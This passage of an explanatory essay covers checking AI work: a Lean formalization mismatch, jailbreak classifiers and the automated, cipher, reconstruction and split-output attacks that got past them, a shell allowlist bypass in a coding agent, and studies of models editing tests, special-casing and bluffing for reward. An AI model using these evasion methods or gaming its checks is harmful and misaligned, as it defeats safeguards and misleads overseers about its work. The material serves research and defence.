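Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that do not depend on F. Controlling m derivatives of N⁻¹F takes m + 4 derivatives of F in the paper and m + 5 in the Lean code, so the Lean result is weaker. The numbers differ because the two proofs sum different infinite series.

A second mismatch is in an estimate of the effect of pressure. The Lean bound includes a quantity that the paper's bound does not, and the proofs differ. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than at "almost every" moment, as in the paper.

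#### Does the mismatch matter?

The Lean code proves the main theorems using its own estimates, so their truth does not depend on the paper's version of Lemma 8.6. The difference would matter to a mathematician who wanted to use that lemma elsewhere and assumed that Lean had checked it. It would also matter to someone reading the paper to learn why the theorems are true, since few people will read the Lean code for that.

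The paper's version may well be correct too. "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong," Hansen told the press, adding that the team does not say it is right either (Reed, 2026, on the news site El-Balad.com). The article's headline misleadingly calls the mismatch a "proof error", since a difference between two proofs is not an error in either of them.

OpenAI's repository describes its contents as formalizations of "the results presented in" the papers. This is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it includes every lemma. Reed's article treats the description as a claim that the two proofs are identical, which goes further than the wording. The article includes no reply from OpenAI.

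Press reports can also make a Lean check sound broader than it is. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of OpenAI's proof. That is fair for the Lean proof but not for the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen recommend that written proofs with Lean versions be peer reviewed like any others, which seems reasonable for anyone who wants to rely on the argument as well as the theorem.

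### Is faithful translation impossible?

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* also makes a much more general claim, that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". The argument starts with an imaginary textbook that contains a numbered list of polynomial equations. Each equation involves a natural number n and several unknowns. For one of these equations, the textbook defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that

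(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1

This identity holds for every number r. But r exists only if N does, and N exists only if there is at least one n for which the equation has no solution. If every n has a solution, the textbook's remark is about a number that doesn't exist, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate it.

Deciding whether N exists can be extremely hard. A program that tries every combination of values will eventually find a solution to an equation if there is one, but otherwise it will search forever. To find N, a program would have to look through infinitely many values of n for one where this search never ends. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen prove that when the equations have nine or more unknowns, no program can give the right answer for all of them, even with access to a solution of the *halting problem*. That problem asks whether a given program will ever stop, and no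 program can solve it in general. They then show that more complicated definitions make the question harder without limit.

Lean does not stop a translator from getting this wrong. The equation x + y − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x = n and y = 0, so N does not exist. But Lean's operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation therefore gets N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity. As with subtraction that stops at zero and the shop program that counts a missing date as zero days, a default value hides the fact that something is missing or out of range.

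#### What the theorem means for a single statement

The proof applies to a translator that must give, for every possible text, either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists. Checking a single statement is much easier. For x + y − n = 0, one line of algebra is enough. Similarly, no program can solve the halting problem, but programmers can often prove that a particular program stops.

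A translator could also be allowed to answer "I don't know". According to the paper, a trustworthy translator would have to do this in many cases. A system that rejects a text whenever the translator gives this answer would lose some good texts, but it would not have to accept a bad one.

Worst cases matter more when there is an attacker, who could deliberately define an object whose existence nobody can settle. But this would work only if the system let the translator assume that the object exists. A system could instead require the attacker to prove that it does.

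The known mismatches are also simpler. A careful reader of both versions can spot the zero in Fermat's theorem, the subtraction in the Goldbach experiment and the extra derivative in Lemma 8.6. The theorem that rules out a perfect automatic translator therefore has little bearing on whether people can check the statement of one important result. The main obstacle to checking it is the amount of reading.

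#### Checking meaning at scale

AI models now produce formal mathematics far faster than people can read it. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work and was about 500,000 lines long. In 2026, Anthropic produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Using AI models to check meaning as well has had mixed results. In May 2026, researchers at Meta announced that they had translated large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Hales lists this as one of the year's milestones. Lean accepted about 45,000 of the project's definitions and theorems, but the project relied mainly on other AI models to check whether they were faithful. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen quote comments from Lean users who were unimpressed by the results. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target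 statements in one book, but a reader of that book could not find any formalized statement without a fatal error. Another reader found that, in the section on algebraic geometry, the system had proved only what was already in Mathlib. These are forum comments about particular books, not a review of the whole project, but they suggest that AI checkers can approve translations that an expert would quickly reject.

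Translating the Lean code back into English and comparing the result with the original text does not remove the problem, because the second translation may be unfaithful too.

ChatGPT did better on the Navier–Stokes comparison. The mathematicians told it they were worried about Lemma 8.6 and asked it to point out any discrepancies. In less than four minutes, it identified the extra derivative and gave the page of the paper and the lines of code where the two versions differed. Telling a model where you suspect a problem could also lead it to report one that isn't there. The mathematicians also checked both proofs by hand, a process they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

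## Do classifiers stop jailbreaks or change their form?

Someone who wants forbidden help from a chatbot needs a text that the chatbot interprets correctly but the checker misinterprets. By contrast, mathematicians who put a theorem into Lean usually want the checker to interpret it correctly.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer has forbidden. The oldest defence is to train the model to refuse. The model is then its own checker, and a role-playing game or an invented emergency may persuade it to comply. A developer can also add a separate classifier that screens requests, replies or both, and blocks anything that scores above a threshold, even if the model has been persuaded to help.

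Classifiers that return only a verdict held up well against the models in training described earlier. Jailbreakers are a harder test because they can study the system and invent new disguises.

### Anthropic's first system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example requests and replies for each category. The researchers then added translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on all of these examples.

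The input classifier screens the request. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the reply stops if the estimate passes a threshold. Because a user could ask for an encoded reply, the researchers also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code.

The classifiers mainly targeted the *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on nearly all the questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur needs reliable help with most of them. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the best anyone managed in the first test. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all steps of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the steps are no longer independent, so a strategy that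 works on one step also works on the others.

In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, the best report showed answers to five.

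The most successful reports mostly exploited the scoring. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long replies that earned points from the automated grader because of their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers "tend to target a system's weakest component", which here was the evaluation. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the classifier had flagged the replies correctly and a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag.

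The prototype was also unusable as a product, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A cheaper version, trained to block chemical-weapons content, did much better:

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Extra refusals of ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The increase in refusals was too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The success rates come from a fixed set of machine-generated attacks. Some of these were designed to get past classifiers, but none could adapt after a failure.

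Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the system, describes a public trial in which people could adapt their attacks. For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on the trial. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included using ciphers, role play and innocent substitutes for the names of dangerous chemicals.

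The trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, which an amateur in a real attack would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to the attacks it saw.

### The 2026 redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing at Anthropic found two classes of attack on the first system. *Reconstruction attacks* scatter fragments of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text and have the model put them back together. *Output obfuscation attacks* get the model to disguise its reply, sometimes so well that nobody could understand it without the request.

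Such disguises make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance even less.

The main fix was an *exchange classifier*, which scores the reply together with the request. This makes disguised replies easier to recognise and helps against reconstruction attacks, because the fragments often come together in a recognisable form once the model starts to answer.

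A classifier this large is expensive to run on every conversation, so the researchers put a cheaper one in front of it. In the final system, this first stage is a *linear probe*. While a language model works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The model has computed those numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. If its score is high enough, the exchange goes on to the larger classifier, and the decision depends on

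final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

About 5.5% of traffic reached the larger classifier. The rest passed on the probe's score alone, so an attack that keeps this score low never reaches the larger classifier. However, the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and together they stopped more attacks than either did alone.

Paid testers attacked four versions of the system, trying to get answers to eight questions about weapons. In the table, a serious break is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. A universal break got it to answer all eight.

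| System | Serious breaks | Universal | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The extra computing that classifiers need has clearly fallen, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at about 1% for the final system. The gain in security is harder to measure because there were so few breaks. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four serious breaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 serious breaks in 993,000 attempts, which is less than half the old rate and stronger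 evidence of improvement. The comparison is still rough because the systems guarded different models and the questions and rewards changed.

The zero for the two-stage system also needs a qualification, because experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a version of the 2025 design, its refusal rate was 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is about a third.

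### Three ways past a fixed boundary

The remaining attacks all use input framing or apply the same technique to the reply. For example, suppose the invented shop's chatbot knows the staff discount code, BLUE42, and a classifier blocks any reply that reveals it. A customer who persuades the chatbot to share the code still has to get it past the classifier.

The chatbot could write the code in a cipher. A new encoding produces text unlike any of the classifier's training examples, but the customer can easily decode it. The shop can train the classifier on more encodings, but never on all of them.

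Alternatively, the chatbot could reveal half of the code on Monday and the other half on Tuesday. The classifier accepts both replies (A(c₁) = A(c₂) = 1 in the earlier notation), and arguably it is right both times, because neither half is useful alone. The harm comes from having both halves, but the classifier never scores them together. Changing the threshold can't fix this unless it becomes so strict that it also blocks the harmless parts.

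The customer and the chatbot might also agree beforehand that certain flowers stand for certain characters. The reply is then a list of flowers that could equally be real gardening advice. A classifier that sees only the reply can't distinguish a coded list from an identical list of real advice, so it will misjudge one of them however well it was trained. The solution is to give it the missing context, which the exchange classifier has unless the agreement was made in another conversation.

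Real attacks mix these methods. A reconstruction attack splits up the request and may also ask for the reply in code.

### Two readers of one text

Security engineers knew about this problem long before chatbots. When one program checks an input and another acts on it, the check is reliable only if both interpret the input the same way. In 1998, Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed that attackers could exploit differences in interpretation to evade network monitors. Data crosses a network in pieces, and the monitor sometimes reassembled them differently from the computer it was protecting, so it approved a different message from the one the computer received.

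The same fault has appeared in AI coding agents, which run commands on a programmer's computer. Users of Google's agent Gemini CLI could keep an *allowlist* of commands that the agent may run without asking. In July 2025, the security company Tracebit disclosed that the agent identified a line of instructions by its first command. The shell, the program that carries out the instructions, could also run further commands in the same line, so a harmless command from the list could carry a harmful one past the check. The rule was sensible, and the attack didn't require talking a language model into misjudging the line. It worked because the check and the shell interpreted the line differently. Google has since fixed this.

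For a simple command language, engineers can prevent this by making the checker split the line exactly as the shell does, or by making it refuse any line it cannot fully account for. But ordinary language has no official interpretation for a classifier to copy. A chatbot and its classifier are usually different models, and the classifier is often smaller because it has to run on little compute. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) warns that a more capable chatbot can be easier to attack, because it may understand a language or encoding that a weaker monitor does not.

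The probe in Anthropic's final system narrows this gap. It reads the chatbot's own activations, so it may flag a text that the chatbot has decoded even if another model couldn't decode it. That may be one reason the probe and the external classifier make different mistakes. But the probe is still a trained classifier with a threshold, so it may miss some harmful exchanges.

### Limits in principle

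Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that better training cannot solve the problem completely. Their central proof is about a filter that judges the model's output by its meaning. It rests on three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation, such as a cipher, that the user describes.
- A forbidden text is still forbidden after a transformation that the user can reverse.
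- The filter does not know which transformations the user can reverse.

Suppose the filter permits some text p and forbids some text q. There is a reversible transformation that turns q into p, such as one that swaps the two and leaves all other texts alone. If the model applies it to q, it outputs p, which the user can turn back into q. The filter cannot rule out that p is a transformed q, so it has to forbid p. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so a filter that forbids even one text must forbid them all.

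The proof is valid, but its transformation is little use to an attacker, because anyone who could describe the swap would already have q. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker needs a method that works without knowing the answer, such as encryption. Encrypted text usually looks like nonsense, and a filter can refuse nonsense, though it will wrongly reject some harmless text. Disguises that read naturally are harder to catch but also harder for the model to maintain without mistakes. The drop from 74.2% to 32.3% on science questions shows how far a 2025 model was from meeting the first assumption. Glukhov and colleagues expect models with tools for running code to come closer.

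The proof also does not cover filters that receive the request as well as the reply. For those, Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can predict what every other program will do. A request can contain instructions that amount to a program, so a filter may be unable to predict the result without running it. Strictly, the theorem does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but virus detection shows how hard the task is in practice. An exchange classifier partly avoids this difficulty because it can check the output as the model follows the instructions, without having to predict it.

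#### Combining permitted answers

Their other argument concerns what they call a *mosaic prompt*, in which a user asks for several harmless things in separate conversations, without disguising any of them, and combines the answers into something harmful. A malicious program, for example, may consist of functions that are each useful in ordinary software. A filter that examines one conversation at a time can judge every request correctly and still fail to stop the user from assembling the program.

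A user can extract a forbidden text even if the checker permits only two replies. One reply can stand for 0 and the other for 1, so the user recovers the text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests.

The mosaic argument assumes that the user knows which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Any model will supply the letters of the alphabet, but someone who knows how to arrange them into a forbidden text doesn't need the model. So how much a mosaic helps depends on how much of the difficulty is in producing the parts rather than in choosing and combining them. A skilled programmer might save some time, but an amateur who wants to make a weapon may not know what to ask.

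Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, using access controls and user monitoring rather than relying on a better filter. Developers now do much of this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about a model with advanced hacking skills, describes monitoring across conversations and stricter limits for accounts that look risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions. Anthropic blocks some routine professional security work in its model Claude Fable 5 until it has better ways to confirm who is asking. Attackers can get around identity checks by stealing or borrowing a trusted account.

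### The effort it takes now

UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, but the effort required had increased. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards on biological misuse in one leading model and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new method. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

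Among the models in a public competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The effort companies put into their defences mattered much more.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The only feedback the attack received was whether the classifier had blocked each attempt.

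| Target | Attempts | Cost | Average score on harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | about $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with better prompting |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 800,000 | about $210 | 75.6% |

The score is the share of specific technical details that the answers contained. Against Anthropic's system it had been zero before the attack.

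The low prices understate the effort involved, because the method took months to develop. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. OpenAI had also agreed not to ban the accounts used to attack its classifier, whereas hundreds of thousands of attempts would normally attract attention. UK AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, and doubts that improving the classifier alone would be enough. Both companies have since added defences against this attack.

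Newer systems have held out for longer. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, several teams, including UK AISI, attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic reports that none found a universal jailbreak. But researchers at Amazon soon got past the safeguards far enough for the model to identify some software vulnerabilities. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reports that this led to a US government export-control order. Anthropic argued in its defence that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

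That reply raises the question of what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic has since drafted a scale that grades jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores zero. The scale is more informative than counting every forbidden answer as a failure, but it also lets a company describe a broken safeguard as harmless, so it matters who does the grading.

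#### What honest users pay

Some of the improvement comes from blocking more requests. Anthropic gives Fable 5's classifiers a wider "safety margin" than earlier models had, meaning they block more requests that are probably harmless. Blocked requests in sensitive fields go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to SecurityWeek, at least 95% of early sessions never triggered this switch, so up to 5% did. That is a much heavier burden on users than the 0.05% refusal rate of the 2026 weapons classifiers, though a weaker answer is better than a refusal. Many legitimate uses of hacking skills look just like attacks, so classifiers in this field are bound to block more honest users.

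### Did attackers succeed less often?

Classifiers clearly stopped most jailbreaks in a fixed set of attacks. The success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, which is too large a drop to be measurement error, but those attacks could not switch to new targets.

The tests with adaptive attackers support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Paid attackers spent thousands of hours to find a handful of serious breaks, where minutes had once been enough. Attackers who persuaded the chatbot now also had to disguise or divide the text to get it past the classifier. Some participants avoided the classifier altogether by exploiting the grader or the faulty cut-off. The attacks moved, but they became much less effective, since the new methods take more skill and often yield worse answers.

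A well-equipped attacker loses much less. UK AISI's automated method shows that a team with expertise, months to work and accounts that don't get banned could still defeat the classifiers of early 2026. Developers are responding with other layers of defense, including the model's own refusals, which classifiers were supposed to back up. OpenAI reports that Astra itself refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

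These figures don't include attackers who give up on a guarded system and go elsewhere. UK AISI found it much easier to jailbreak the same models on subjects other than biological misuse. Anyone who runs an *open-weight* model, which users can download and modify, can cheaply remove its refusal training and run it without a classifier. In a developer's own records, such a departure would look like a success for the classifier.

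## What do models do when the rule is a test suite?

A model that writes code can often read the file of tests that checks its work, whereas jailbreakers have to find a classifier's boundary by trial and error. Developers use such tests to train models as well as to grade them. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, a model writes a program, a second program runs the tests on it, and the result becomes the reward.

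A test suite is weak because it tries only a few of the possible inputs. A program can behave as intended on all of those, and so pass, but still be wrong on others.

Suppose the invented shop asks a model to write its refund rule as a function of two inputs, the days since purchase and whether the item is unopened. The owner supplies three tests:

| Days since purchase | Unopened | Expected result |
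|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | refund |
| 45 | yes | no refund |
| 10 | no | no refund |

Both of these functions pass all three tests, and both are wrong:

refund = (days < 40) and (unopened = yes)

refund = (days = 10) and (unopened = yes)

The lenient function pays refunds between day 31 and day 39, after the shop's deadline. The other function rejects all refunds except those for unopened items returned on exactly day 10.

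If the number of days runs from 0 to 99, there are 200 possible inputs. The lenient function is wrong on 9 of them and the day-10 function on 30. A test on a random input has a 4.5% chance of exposing the lenient function, so 15 such tests would still miss it about half the time. Two tests, with unopened items on day 30 and day 31, expose both functions.

### Ways to pass without doing the task

A programmer could write the lenient function by mistake, but the day-10 function looks as if its author worked backwards from the tests. This is *special-casing*, in which a program recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

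A model can also exploit a weak rule without special-casing particular tests. If the tests for a sorting program check only that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Fresh inputs usually expose special-casing, but adding more tests of the same kind would not catch this program.

*Interfering with the grader* means leaving the program wrong and changing the tests, how they compare results, or the recorded score. Better tests don't prevent this if the model can edit them.

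### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Cheating is often hard to tell from an honest but odd-looking solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by using coding tasks that nobody can pass honestly. The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, which has short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which has real bugs from large open-source projects. A language model then altered the tests to contradict the written task.

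The "one-off" version changed one expected value in the tests, so a function that should return 4 had to return 5 to pass. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added the altered one, so the same call had to return both 4 and 5. The instructions told the models to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The more capable of the eight models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

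Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that special-cased the tests, or functions that counted their calls and returned a different answer the second time. A few programs returned an object that counts as equal to anything. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests made up more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, and each method made up more than 14% of their cheating.

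The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems. When told to follow the description and pass all the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. When told to stop and report any flawed test, it cheated on 1%. Wording mattered much less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% of tasks under a looser wording and 54% under the strict one. Giving it a way to end the task and call for a human lowered its rate from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Much of the two models' cheating seems to have come from having no acceptable way to give up. But Claude Opus 4.1 rarely used the exit.

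Zhong and colleagues also used language models to monitor for cheating, and these caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) likewise found an AI judge highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheats on LiveCodeBench problems. Adding tests that the models had never seen improved detection only slightly.

### Lists in place of rules

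In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a weak checking rule that models can exploit without touching any tests. Their puzzles describe a set of trains, give each train's direction, and ask for a logical rule that explains the directions. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car.

The ordinary checker applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and compares the resulting directions with the correct ones. It therefore also accepts a bare list ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west"), which contains no rule for predicting the direction of a new train.

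To catch such lists, the researchers renamed every train and car and kept their colours and other features. The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but the list fails because train 0 no longer exists. An answer that passes the ordinary check and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles:

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250 puzzles properly solved |
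|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% |

Most shortcuts came on hard puzzles, and GPT-5 mini took more of them when it had more time to reason. Some were lists of individual cars disguised as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1, or car 10_1, and so on."

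Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to training with verifiable rewards, because the eight models they class as trained without such rewards took none. The comparison is suggestive, but they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Two of the three OLMo models, which definitely had this training, also took no shortcuts. The third, OLMo-3.1, had the same training as OLMo-3 32B but for longer, which fits the idea that shortcuts take time to emerge.

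### The model or the rule?

A loophole matters only if a model uses it, and models differ greatly in how often they do. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each scenario was run five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

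| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here covers more than beating a test suite. For instance, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

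Every model faced the same scenarios, so the rules cannot explain why cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. Google's Gemini 4 models all had rates below 20%, so a developer's newer models can cheat far less than its earlier ones under the same rules. The ranking near the top is less certain because the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

Even a low cheating rate does not make the rule safe. With about 125 runs per model, 0.8% is roughly one cheat. At that rate, a model would cheat about eight times in 1,000 attempts, and if those attempts were part of its training, every cheat that passed the tests would earn a reward.

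How often models cheat also depends on the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step jobs with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check or working out the answer from nearby files. Models that almost never cheated on the standard jobs cheated more on harder versions.

Agents are also more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the agents heard that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated. One agent's discovery can therefore make a rare exploit common among agents that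 share their work.

### How much wrong code do real tests accept?

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines the tests rather than the models. The main audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that human engineers reviewed. For each task, an AI attacker saw the bug report, the tests and the start of the reference fix, then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran the passing patches and the reference fix on the same inputs and compared the results.

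| Attacker | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently from the reference | Same, on an input described in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of the study gave 28.6% instead of 22.4% because, in three of the 14 tasks it counted, the attacker's supposedly wrong patches were the correct fix. The right-hand column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs from the reference on some unusual input may be a legitimate alternative.

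The tests were the same in all three rows, so the measured share of faulty suites depends on which attacker is used. Rajan recommends always naming the attacker along with the rate. This year's model may find faults in a suite that seemed sound against last year's.

These figures measure what the tests would accept, but models that are not trying to cheat submit far less wrong code. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches on another benchmark, DeepSWE, from the five highest-scoring models with downloadable patches, and confirmed 12 as wrong (0.9%). The rate was higher in data that developers had used to train a coding agent. An AI review of 873 patches that had passed their tests and whose text differed from the reference judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. One of these matched the random numbers used in the test to answers in a prepared table. No person labelled these cases, and two other AI reviews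 put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%.

Some tests are stronger. Rajan gave an AI agent up to an hour on each of 61 scientific tasks to find a way to fool the grader, and it never succeeded.

### Training on leaky tests

If so many tests accept wrong code, training on them might make models worse at programming. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this in July 2026, with its main analyses fixed in advance. A small coding model trained on 250 short Python tasks. In one version, the reward came from the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it came from about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, and each version ran five times for 400 steps.

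The main result was null. On new tasks, the model trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 percentage points ahead. Zhang had decided beforehand to treat any gap below 1.5 points as negligible, and the upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points. The result was the same for two other small models.

The original tests overstated the model's performance during training by 8.37 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that about 48% were definitely wrong. The others included cases where the extra tests were at fault. Training therefore regularly rewarded buggy programs, yet the model did not become noticeably worse.

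The wrong programs were mostly ordinary mistakes that the model had already made before training, and their share did not grow, probably because the gaps in the tests had nothing in common. A mistake that passes the tests for one task doesn't help on the next, so the model has no general habit to learn. Listing the trains, by contrast, works on every puzzle, and so did padding the explanations in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments that fit this explanation, in which wrongly accepted answers did serious damage if they followed a pattern and much less if they were random.

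This makes the share of faulty tests a poor guide to the harm from training on them. One gap shared by every task may do more harm than many unrelated gaps. But Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model trained for longer might find a trick that works across tasks, which these models missed.

Before training the model, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from it and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This check takes little compute, and it predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong code (a rank correlation of 0.80).

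### Paying for a claim that nobody tests

A reward can go wrong even when the checker is right about everything it tests. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether short Python programs were correct. A model that answers "buggy" has to supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm the failure by running the program on that input. No set of tests can confirm the answer "correct" in general.

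In one example, a program is supposed to find the nth term of a sequence that starts at a and rises by d each time. The right formula is a + (n − 1)d, but the program uses a + (n − 2)d. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, it returns 7 instead of 9, so these inputs show that the program has a bug.

The experiment paid b whenever the model answered "correct", and r for "buggy" with a valid failing input. Calling a buggy program correct is therefore a bluff that always pays. If the model finds a valid input with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average, so honesty pays better only when

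pr / b > 1

One of the models started with a probability of p = 0.735 of proving the bug when it made an honest attempt on a buggy program. If a proven bug and a bluff each earn 1 point, an honest attempt earns only 0.735 points on average. The reward for a proven bug has to exceed 1/0.735 = 1.36 points before an honest attempt earns more than a bluff.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven settings, which also included logic problems and a reward for answering "I don't know" to maths questions. The model ended up bluffing nearly all the time in most runs well below the threshold, but in no run above it.

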